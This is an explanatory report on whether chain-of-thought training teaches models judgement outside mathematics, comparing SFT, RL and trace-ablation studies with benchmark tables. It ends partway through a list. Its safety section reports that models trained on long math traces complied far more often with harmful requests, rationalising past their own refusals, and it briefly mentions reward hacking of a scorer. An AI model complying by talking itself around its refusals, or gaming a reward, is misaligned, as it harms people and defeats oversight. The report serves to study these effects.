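# Do reasoning traces teach AI models to judge? Evidence from chain-of-thought training beyond mathematics

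## What a reasoning trace is, and what would show that it teaches judgement

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. For example, to work out how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, a model might write that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 plus 6 is 11, then answer 11. The practice goes back to January 2022, when *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect of placing eight worked examples like this one before a question. With these examples and no further training, Google's PaLM model set a new record on a standard collection of grade-school word problems.

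Developers soon began to train models on traces as well as prompt for them. An early method, STaR, had a model write traces, kept the ones that reached the correct answer, and trained the model on those. Much of this work has stayed with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such training helps with decisions that no program can check. In early 2025 Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* made the optimistic case that written steps let a model keep intermediate results in view and spend more computation on harder questions, and that neither benefit is specific to mathematics. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained small models on scientific argumentation, describes the opposite outcome, "reasoning mimicry", in which models produce well-formed but shallow chains of steps that fail to generalise.

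### How a model learns from a trace

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It is first trained on a very large body of text. At each position, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, which lowers the sum of −log P(next token, given all tokens before it). The model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text, and running again on the longer text. A reasoning trace can affect the answer because it is part of the model's input by the time the model reaches the answer.

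Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same exercise on a smaller set of chosen texts, each a question with a reply to imitate word by word. The reply can take two forms:

- label-only training: question → answer
- trace supervision: question → trace → answer

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, write label-only training as f(x) → y and trace supervision as f(x) → (r, y), where x is the input, y is the label and r is the trace, which they call the "rationale". Label-only training raises log P(y given x), while trace supervision raises log P(r given x) + log P(y given x and r). If the last line of a trace all but states the verdict, the label is easy to predict from the trace, and nearly all the learning goes into writing the trace. Shi and colleagues also point out that when training averages its error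 over all tokens, a long rationale outweighs a label of a few tokens, and the model may learn the label badly.

The traces are usually written by another model, and training a student model on such a teacher's outputs is called distillation. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual data as triples of question, answer and teacher-written trace, which the student imitates through SFT. On a mathematical question, developers can let the teacher try several times and keep the attempts that reach the correct answer. Shi and colleagues, who worked on Chinese language-understanding tasks, instead showed the teacher the correct label and asked for the reasoning that leads to it, because this produced better rationales. The teacher was therefore justifying a verdict it already had, while the student has to produce the same justification without being shown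 the verdict.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating supplied text. A scorer rewards each attempt by its outcome, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 attempts per question for a model called R1-Zero and rewarded only a correct answer and a required format. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 are right, a right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. The same weight applies to every step in an attempt, sound or unsound, so the reward doesn't directly measure the quality of the reasoning.

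The method raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, but Guo and colleagues had no reliable rule for assigning rewards on tasks such as writing. A second model can score these tasks, but the model being trained may then raise its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. They therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last RL stage.

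### Judgement tasks, and the tasks in between

In a judgement task, the verdict depends on weighing several considerations, and no mechanical check settles it. An employer choosing between two applicants for office manager faces such a task. One applicant has twelve years of experience and a lukewarm reference; the other has three years, a glowing reference and better command of the software. The employer can't check the choice the way one can check that x = 5 solves 3x + 5 = 20, by putting the 5 back into the equation. Two careful employers can agree on every fact about both applicants and still choose differently. Studies of judges similarly find that they share perceptions but give them different weights.

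A bare verdict also reveals little about how someone reached it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical distillation, notes that a diagnosis packs symptoms, tests, exclusions and rival diagnoses into one short label. Training on traces is appealing for judgement because a trace can spell out what the label leaves out. But checking the label does little to verify a long trace, and in that audit the answers got better while the written reasoning got worse.

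Few experiments use tasks as open-ended as hiring, because researchers need an answer to score against. Many use tasks that fall between hiring and mathematics, such as deciding what stance a text takes, whether a message is harmful, or how a court ruled. The labels for these tasks are fairly settled, but by agreement or authority rather than proof. Shi and colleagues, for instance, kept a label if it matched the majority vote of three commercial models and sent the rest to human annotators. High accuracy on such data means agreement with those models or annotators, which has some value but is different from solving an equation correctly.

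### Four things a trace might teach

Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand past hiring decisions, each with a trace, and its choices improve. The improvement could come from any of four things. (The division is this report's own; the studies themselves draw the lines in various places.)

The model may have learned general habits, such as checking a claim before relying on it or dropping a line of thought that fails. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, single out verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. It may have learned a list of considerations to look at: experience, references, software skills. It may have learned criterion weights, the explicit or implicit numbers that set how much each consideration counts towards the verdict. Or it may have learned only a format,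 so that it writes three hundred balanced-sounding words and then makes the same choice it would have made without them.

Reasoning habits could help on almost any task. A list of considerations could help at least on similar tasks, since much of what matters when hiring an office manager also matters when hiring a head of sales. The weight given to each consideration may be specific to one employer, and a model that applies the same weights for another employer will be confidently wrong. Copying the format of a trace is imitation on any task.

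### Four tests

Reading the traces will not show which of these a model has learned, because a model can copy the phrase "let me check" without checking anything. Four kinds of experiment can show this, at least in combination: comparing training on traces with training on labels alone, testing a kind of task that training left out, changing the standard of judgement, and altering or removing the trace. The table gives the result to expect from each experiment if the traces taught only one of these things.

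| If the traces taught only | Gain over label-only training | Gain on a held-out task | After a change of standard | If someone alters the training traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Yes | Yes, even on distant tasks | Gain survives | Survives wrong facts, suffers from scrambled steps |
| Considerations | Yes | Yes, on related tasks | Gain survives if the prompt states the new weights | Gain goes once traces discuss the wrong things |
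| Weights | Small, as verdicts alone can teach weights | Little | Verdicts still follow the old standard | Gain goes once traces weigh things differently |
| Format or length | None, or what any filler would give | None, or what any filler would give | Nothing of substance to carry over | Gain survives almost anything |

A model can learn a great deal from answers alone, so improvement after training on traces is weak evidence that the traces helped. A stronger test compares the trace-trained model with a label-only control, a second copy trained on the same examples without the traces. If the two copies do equally well, the traces added nothing; if the trace-trained copy does worse, the traces hurt performance; if it does better, something in the traces helped, though the control cannot identify what. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which uses questions with conflicting evidence, comes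 close to this design. Both copies share the base training data, starting model and optimiser, and the trace-trained copy sees only 27 or 48 extra examples.

Controls can mislead in two ways. First, they may not be strictly label-only. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted the exploratory thinking from their traces but kept a step-by-step summary, so their comparison measures the value of exploration, not of written steps in general. Second, if the starting model already writes traces, training it on bare answers can destroy that ability. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this failure in small reasoning models. The trace-trained copy may then score higher only because the control got worse. Testing the original starting model alongside both trained copies would show whether this had happened.

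Transfer means improvement on a kind of task that was absent from the training data. New applicants for the same employer are only held-out examples of a trained task, whereas choosing between grant proposals could be a held-out task. Shi and colleagues test for transfer by training on every type of task except the one they test. A gain over the label-only copy on that task suggests that the model learned habits or considerations, while a gain only on the trained task is consistent with weights or a memorised pattern. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model may have good habits but know too little about grants.

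Longer versions of a trained problem are a weaker test than a held-out task, but in one such case it can be worked out mathematically when a model has learned a procedure. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a very simple attention model trained on traces of gradient descent, a method that reduces an error by repeated small corrections, solving linear regression. Each trace has K steps, and the test is whether the model can continue correctly past step K. Let τ be the number of training tasks, and α the number of examples in each task, both divided by the number of dimensions of the problem. In the limit of large problems, the model recovers the exact rule when τ(K − 1) exceeds both 1 and 1/α. For a 100-dimensional problem with 200 examples per task, that takes a little over 100 tasks with two-step traces, or a little over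 25 with five-step traces. Below the threshold, in this example, the model applies the rule only in the directions its training covered, and the error grows as it continues. A finite stock of traces can therefore teach a reusable procedure, but the result may not carry over to judgement, because gradient descent has a correct next step and weighing a reference against experience may not.

**The change of standard.** Here the case stays the same and the rule for judging it changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, ran a plain version with a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. At test the prompt announced a new value, 5 or 7. As a further check, the researchers announced a new value but went on scoring by the old one, so that only a model stuck in the old rule would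 do well. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 7 | New value announced, old value scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Answers, with varied card values | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Traces | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Traces, with varied card values | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The model trained only on answers had learned the old rule so thoroughly that it ignored the prompt. Training on traces fixed this, but varying the card values in answer-only training largely fixed it too. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the test renamed the moves, answer-only training with varied names scored 0.85 to 0.91, while training on traces scored 0.21 to 0.43 with the same model. A study that tests judgement by changing the standard therefore needs a comparison model trained on labels alone,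 under several standards. All these scores are probably somewhat high, because Lin and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests.

The equivalent test for the hiring model is to give it a new employer who says that references come first. This is harder than the card game, where a card's value can be looked up, because the employer's rule doesn't specify how many years of experience a good reference outweighs.

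Researchers can alter or remove traces before training a model and measure how its accuracy changes. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 4,618 mathematical traces. Training on intact traces raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 66.3%. Traces that ended in wrong answers still gave 63.1%, and traces with half their digits replaced at random gave 64.2%, but traces with all their steps shuffled gave only 56.1%. When two thirds of the steps were deleted from the traces, the trained model wrote nine times as much as it had before training and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its accuracy was lower. Format and length clearly did not produce the gain in this experiment. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar result on an arithmetic puzzle, with a model that went on to reinforcement learning after training on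 the traces. Traces with wrong solutions but good reasoning habits worked as well as correct ones, while filler of equal length had no effect.

Experiments with swapped traces, where each problem carries the trace of an unrelated one, have given less consistent results. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on swapped traces solved mazes about as well as one trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar mazes. The model trained on correct traces, in turn, beat one trained on solutions alone. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested swapped traces on synthetic word problems. The model solved 82% of familiar problems but only about 17% of harder ones, where always answering zero would earn 15%. It did best on problems of up to four operations, which a model can perhaps solve without usable steps.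 That may explain the 82%, but it does not explain the maze result. Because swapped traces worked in mazes, beating a model trained on solutions alone is weak evidence that the content of a trace taught anything.

The trace can also be altered later, when the trained model is answering. Wei and colleagues tried two early versions through prompting alone, one with a row of dots in place of the steps and one with the steps after the answer, and both did about as well as no steps. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) cuts a trace short and forces another model to answer from what remains. On competition mathematics, success depended largely on whether the remaining text already contained the answer. A test on hiring could have the same problem, since a half-finished trace may already contain the words "the second applicant seems stronger". A better alteration changes one consideration in the trace,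 such as turning the lukewarm reference into a warm one, and leaves the rest alone. If such changes never affect the choice, the written reasons don't produce it, although, as Puduppully and colleagues caution about faulty traces, the model may still be doing useful reasoning that it doesn't write down.

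## Training on mathematics: what carries over to code, science and open-ended answers

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on what they called non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions. They concluded that most of the models that did well at mathematics had failed to carry those gains over to other kinds of tasks.

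The training method seemed to matter most. All nine models trained by SFT got worse on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by RL got better. Eight of the nine SFT models did improve on the other reasoning tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because seven of the SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose. All six RL models started from base models, which have had only general training on text.

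Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with a single base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, and 47,000 mathematical problems. They trained one copy by SFT for one and a half passes over traces from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after discarding traces with wrong answers. They trained another by RL, with a reward for correct answers. Both copies learned to reason in writing, so neither is a control trained only on labels.

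### Working out the Transferability Index

To measure how far a gain in mathematics carries over, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each benchmark:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

The next step is to average the relative gains within each group of four benchmarks. The index for a group is its average divided by the average for mathematics, times 100. At 100, scores in the group rose as much as scores in mathematics, in relative terms. Below zero, they fell. These are the scores from the controlled experiment, in per cent:

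| Group | Benchmark | Base model | SFT on traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
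| | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy's relative gains in mathematics are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. Its gains on the non-reasoning tasks are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. The index is 0.516 / 1.759 × 100 = 29.3, as the paper reports. The same calculation for the SFT copy gives −0.648 / 1.571 × 100 = −41.2, which also matches the paper.

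The paper's indices for other reasoning don't match its benchmark scores. It reports 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT, a clear win for RL, but the scores give 83.9 and 85.7, with SFT slightly ahead. Someone may have copied the wrong number, since 68.6 is also the SFT copy's score on ACPBench. ACPBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, accounts for nearly all of both indices. The base model scored only 10.7 on it, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. A rise from 10.7 to 65 or more counts as a gain of over 500%, while no other benchmark in the group shows a gain above 37%. Without ACPBench, the index is 15.0 for RL and −0.5 for SFT.

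So RL probably did transfer better than SFT to other reasoning, but the index is poor evidence for it. The raw scores are better evidence, especially in programming, where RL raised the score by 11 points and SFT lowered it by 8. In science the two copies scored nearly the same. RL's positive index on the non-reasoning tasks also depends heavily on CoQA, where the base model again started very low. Without CoQA, RL's index falls from 29.3 to 4.6, while SFT's only moves from −41.2 to −37.4.

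Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also exaggerate a loss. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT copy on replies that the teacher wrote with its thinking mode off. This copy lost less on the non-reasoning tasks than the trace-trained one, an average of 45% against 65%, but its index is −250.2 because it gained so little in mathematics.

It is harder to tell how much ability the SFT copies really lost. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.7 on HaluEval with thinking mode off and 5.5 with it on. Its IFEval score fell from 90.5 to 42.9 with the same change. Turning on thinking mode can't erase a model's knowledge, so such low scores may partly mean that the answer came in the wrong form or too late. Long thinking can't be the whole explanation, because the copy trained without it scored only 3.3 on HaluEval.

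Some of the failures were real. The researchers asked each copy to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL copy wrote the email, but the SFT copy produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive text about what the instruction meant and never wrote it.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. They had each copy write a reply and checked where the base model would have ranked each token among the possible next tokens. In the reply to the email request, 14 tokens had changed rank after RL and 158 after SFT. A second measure, of change inside the model, supports this explanation less. On the non-reasoning tasks, it was almost the same for RL (36.9) and SFT (38.2), although the scores moved in opposite directions.

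### Does SFT only memorise?

Earlier in 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues had summed up their results on synthetic tasks as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", and the results on mathematics seemed to extend that conclusion. Ren and colleagues dispute it. In April 2026 they reported training the same base model on 20,480 mathematical traces, again from Qwen3-32B and all with verified answers. After one pass through the data, they found much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. The AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 44.3, but science scores rose only 3 points and instruction following fell from 64.2 to 54.3.

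Training then ran for eight passes instead of one. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests. Its score has no natural unit and comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| | Before training | 20 steps | 80 steps (one pass) | 320 steps | 640 steps (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
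| MATH500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.53 | −1.94 | 0.53 | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern dip and recovery. The last row suggests that it happened because the model learned to write long answers before it learned to make good use of the length. After 20 steps, its science answers averaged 23,300 tokens, out of a permitted 32,768, and its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. As training went on, the answers became shorter and more often correct. The same pattern appeared with traces from another teacher (DeepSeek-R1) and with programming traces.

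Repetition mattered more than fresh material. With the number and size of training steps held equal, a model trained for eight passes over about 2,500 traces scored 59.9% in science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,480. Training can also go on too long. Scores fell again, even in mathematics, after sixteen passes at twice the learning rate with no reduction over time.

Stopping training too early probably explains only part of the losses that Huan and colleagues found. Their SFT model scored 42.3 on instruction following after one and a half passes through the data, while the one in the later study scored 54.3 after a single pass. On HaluEval, scores fell from 35.7 to 2.3 in the earlier study but rose from 54.7 to 76.0 in the later one. Both studies used the same base model and traces from the same teacher. The amount of training is unlikely to explain a difference this large.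 A likelier cause is that the two groups prompted the models and read their answers differently.

The two groups' RL results differ just as much. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of their model with RL and another with SFT, using the same questions and number of updates. The RL copy scored at best 19.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0 for the SFT copy. Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7 with RL from the same base model. Ren and colleagues warn against treating their comparison as a general ranking of the two methods, because RL is sensitive to reward design and they did not match total computation.

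The slogan doesn't hold as a general rule. SFT on mathematical traces can produce large gains in science and programming, and in the card game that Lin and colleagues used, models trained with SFT on traces also handled new rules. SFT still seems easier to get wrong, because a short run or a poor set of solutions can leave the model worse than it was before training.

### Full traces against short solutions

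Ren and colleagues made the comparison that bears most directly on traces. They used SFT to train copies of the same model on three sets of about 20,000 examples. Math-CoT contains math questions with full traces. Math-NoCoT has the same questions but keeps only the short worked solution that follows the thinking. Countdown-CoT contains full traces for Countdown, a toy arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 94 from 4, 6 and 25, a player might try 25 + 4 × 6, see that 49 is too low, go back, and find 4 × 25 − 6.

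| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Math-CoT | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Math-NoCoT | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Countdown-CoT | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

In science and programming, training on full traces beat training on short solutions by 15 points, but short solutions did better on instruction following and open-ended answers. Scoring the open-ended answers with two further reward models gave the same result. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which they say depend less on long reasoning. Full traces still improved the base model's open-ended answers, though by less than training on short solutions, which takes less compute.

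The quality of short solutions also matters. A fourth copy was trained on human-written solutions to the same questions, many of which were terse or skipped steps. Its science score fell to 38.4 and its programming score to 20.4, both below the base model's scores. Anyone who tested SFT only on data like this would conclude that it doesn't generalise.

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (July 2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had found a similar split between long traces and short solutions. They compared five ways of training on mathematics: further general training on mathematical text, SFT on questions from science and engineering, SFT on short solutions, SFT on long traces, and RL. The first two gave mixed results. Short solutions, whether in words or in code, lowered scores on six of eight general reasoning benchmarks. Long traces and RL mostly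 helped. RL, for instance, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on LogiQA, a test of logic in everyday language, from 54.8 to 63.9, but did not improve its results in science.

These five results come from different starting models, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but one pair can be compared directly. The model s1.1 was trained on 1,000 problems, most of them mathematical, with long traces. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten those traces to about 420 tokens each, then trained a second copy on the shortened traces.

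| | LogiQA | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | GPQA-Diamond | CRUX (predicting what code does) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.4 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 69.3 |
| Long traces | 73.9 | 37.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Shortened traces | 59.6 | 21.1 | 53.5 | 52.1 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the shortened version as consistently worse than the starting model, but it gained 3.5 points in science. The long version wasn't uniformly better than the starting model, as the last column shows. It also used about ten times as many tokens on each science question.

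Training on a small number of long traces can be enough to improve performance beyond mathematics. LIMO, another model in the study, was trained on only 817 examples, all mathematical, and beat its starting model on all six general tests, including by 18 points on ZebraLogic. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO, and its losses on non-reasoning tasks were among the smallest of any SFT model they tested. Nobody in these studies trained a copy on answers alone, so the results don't show how much adding a short solution helps.

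### A toy game and a shared method

Training on Countdown, a game that contains no science, raised the science score from 44.1 to 53.0, more than training on real mathematics with short solutions did. (Elsewhere the paper gives the base model's score as 41.8, which would make the gain 11 points instead of 9.) Ren and colleagues suggest that the procedures in the traces carried over: splitting a problem up, backing out of a dead end, and checking the result. The gains fit this explanation. Countdown did better than short mathematical solutions on competition problems and programming, but worse on MMLU-Pro, where broad knowledge counts for more.

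The science result calls for caution because it held only for the 14-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B scored 41.6% in science after training on Countdown traces and 45.1% after training on short solutions. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at mathematics, scored 25.3% and 35.7%. Ren and colleagues argue that Countdown teaches a way of searching but almost no knowledge, so a model must already have the knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the result.

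The other reason is that the 14-billion-parameter model's science answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000 after Countdown training, and Ren and colleagues didn't train a copy on filler of equal length. Gandhi and colleagues ran that control on their own arithmetic puzzle and found that the filler had no effect, which is some evidence that the procedures matter rather than the length.

If training on a game can help with science, perhaps training data should match a task's method of solution rather than its subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues tested this idea within mathematics in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (October 2026). Their 2,000 problems pair each of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with each of two methods. One method is to find a quantity that stays the same while everything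 else changes. The other is to count the same collection in two ways and set the results equal.

Suppose the test uses probability problems that call for an unchanging quantity. One copy of a model trains on combinatorics problems that call for the same method, and another trains on probability problems solved by double counting, which share only the topic. Each of the four sets serves as the test once, so every set is used for training once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set. A set that is simply better for training therefore can't by itself give shared method or shared topic an overall advantage.

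Training on problems that shared the test problems' solution method beat training on problems that shared their topic in all 20 comparisons across five models, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, on combinatorics problems with an unchanging quantity, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.8% to 25.7% after same-method training, but only to 6.4% after same-topic training. Same-topic training lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 6.3 points. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry and two other methods, and same-method training again did better in all 20 comparisons, by 14.3 points on average. The same-topic problems were closer to the test problems in wording, so similar wording can't explain the advantage of same-method training.

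The advantage varied widely by method, however. In the second experiment, it averaged about 25 points for the pigeonhole principle (among 13 people, two must share a birth month) and about 4 points for counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them. Many pigeonhole problems require finding how many items guarantee a repeat, and one short formula answers most of those, so some of what the models learned may have been that formula. The experiment also had no copy trained on answers alone, so it is unclear whether the worked steps were necessary.

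A method such as the pigeonhole principle is more specific than a habit such as checking, and it has no obvious counterpart in hiring. The closest might be a way of trading off one consideration against another, which a model could learn from hiring decisions and reuse on grant proposals. Goudarzi and colleagues did not test anything of that kind.

### Strong models learn when to backtrack, weak ones copy the length

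Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on identical data. Setting the full traces beside the short solutions at each size shows how much the benefit depends on the model:

| Model size (parameters) | GPQA-Diamond, full traces | GPQA-Diamond, short solutions | AlpacaEval, full traces | AlpacaEval, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.4 | 27.1 | −2.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 billion | 37.9 | 38.2 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
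| 8 billion | 48.5 | 45.1 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 14 billion | 63.3 | 48.3 | 1.42 | 2.11 |

In science, training on full traces instead of short solutions hurt the smallest model badly, made no difference to the next size up, and helped the largest by 15 points. On open-ended answers, short solutions gave better results at every size, but the margin shrank as the models got larger. Perhaps a still larger model would close the gap, but these experiments didn't test one.

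The smallest model's science answers averaged 28,200 tokens by the end of training, close to the limit, so many of them probably never reached a conclusion. On one problem about prime numbers it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of room. The largest model checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and gave the answer. (The smallest model did gain on a few benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, where it went from 22.0 to 33.7. Short solutions took it to 35.6.)

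To see what the largest model had learned, Ren and colleagues measured how well the largest and smallest models predicted each word of eleven long training traces. The largest model's advantage appeared most often on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". It had apparently learned when a trace changes direction, while the smallest model had learned mainly that traces are long. This evidence is only suggestive, because eleven traces is a small sample and the ranking favours words that are frequent anyway.

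Backtracking phrases such as "wait" don't guarantee a good answer. After one pass of training, the 14-billion-parameter model used about 27 of them per 1,000 tokens in its wrong science answers and about 12 in its right ones. By the end of training, it used 10 in wrong answers and 9 in right ones. Phrases about checking a result were more common in right answers for most of the training. Frequent backtracking may mean that a model is failing to solve the problem, and the stronger model improved partly by learning to use these phrases less.

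### The cost in safety

Reasoning habits learned from mathematics can also carry over to harmful requests and make models more likely to comply. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge which replies complied fully. The base model complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 23.3% after training on short solutions and 53.7% after training on full traces. The two training sets had identical questions and final solutions, and neither contained anything harmful, so the difference must come from the exploratory part of the traces. Full traces also led to more compliance than short solutions in the two other models the researchers tested.

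The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on full traces, a model would typically mention the danger, write that the request might be for educational purposes, and then supply the details with some warnings. A phrase detector flagged this kind of rationalising in 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on full traces. The detector flags any reply that contains more than two of its marker phrases, so longer replies are more likely to be flagged, and the true rise may be smaller than the measured one.

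Ren and colleagues hypothesize that long mathematical traces teach a model to persist by looking for another route when one is blocked. On this account, when a request is harmful, the model treats its own tendency to refuse as the obstacle and looks for a way around it. If that is right, a general habit did transfer from mathematics, where the problems never gave the model a reason to stop, to a decision where persistence was the wrong response.

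### Few of the tests involve weighing anything

Nearly every benchmark in these studies has a fixed answer. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, and HaluEval requires a yes or no answer. Programs check whether code works and whether a reply followed an instruction, such as a required format. A model could score well on these tests and still not know how many years of experience a job candidate's glowing reference should outweigh. The scores also don't show whether skill at mathematics predicts anything about moral reasoning.

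Two of the tests come closer to measuring judgement. One uses open-ended requests, where a good answer balances completeness against length, or frankness against tact. The other uses doubtful requests, which generally require weighing helpfulness against harm, although the right response to every request in this test was to refuse. On both tests, models trained on full mathematical traces did worse than models trained on short solutions to the same problems.

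This is weak evidence about judgement. A reward model applies its own fixed standard, and none of these experiments changed that standard to see whether the trained model would adjust. Writing a good reply is also a different task from choosing between two applicants. Even so, the advantage of long traces in science and programming is no reason to expect the same advantage on tasks like these, and the few available scores are evidence against it.

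## Language-understanding tasks: worse on the trained task, better on new ones

Language-understanding tasks are closer to judgement than mathematics is. For example, a model may have to decide whether a post supports a policy or whether two questions mean the same thing. The answer depends on how one reads the text, and there is usually nothing to calculate.

Early evidence suggested that written steps add little on such tasks. For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Across the 1,218 comparisons in those papers, written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with written steps and 56.1 without. The researchers also tested 14 models themselves and found the same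 pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the reply. They concluded that written steps mainly help a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results.

Later work showed that such gains are hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. On competition mathematics, written steps raised one commercial model's score by 2.7 points over direct answers when the model was only asked not to reason in them, and by 16.0 points when the researchers began the answer for it and cut it off after a few words. Sprague and colleagues had checked that direct answers came early in the reply, so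 their own tests are less exposed to this problem than those in the papers they surveyed. Their finding about language may also hold up, since Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

### Five ways to train on the same labels

All of that concerns prompting. To study training, Shi and colleagues built NLURC, a collection of 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 types of task, with 252,507 rationales written by Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model. They used it to train Qwen1.5-Chat models of four sizes in five ways. With x for the text, y for the label and r for the rationale, these are:

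- Label-Only: x → y
- Reason: x → r, then y (the usual form of trace supervision)
- Explain: x → y, then r
- Mix: separate examples of x → y and x → r, shuffled together
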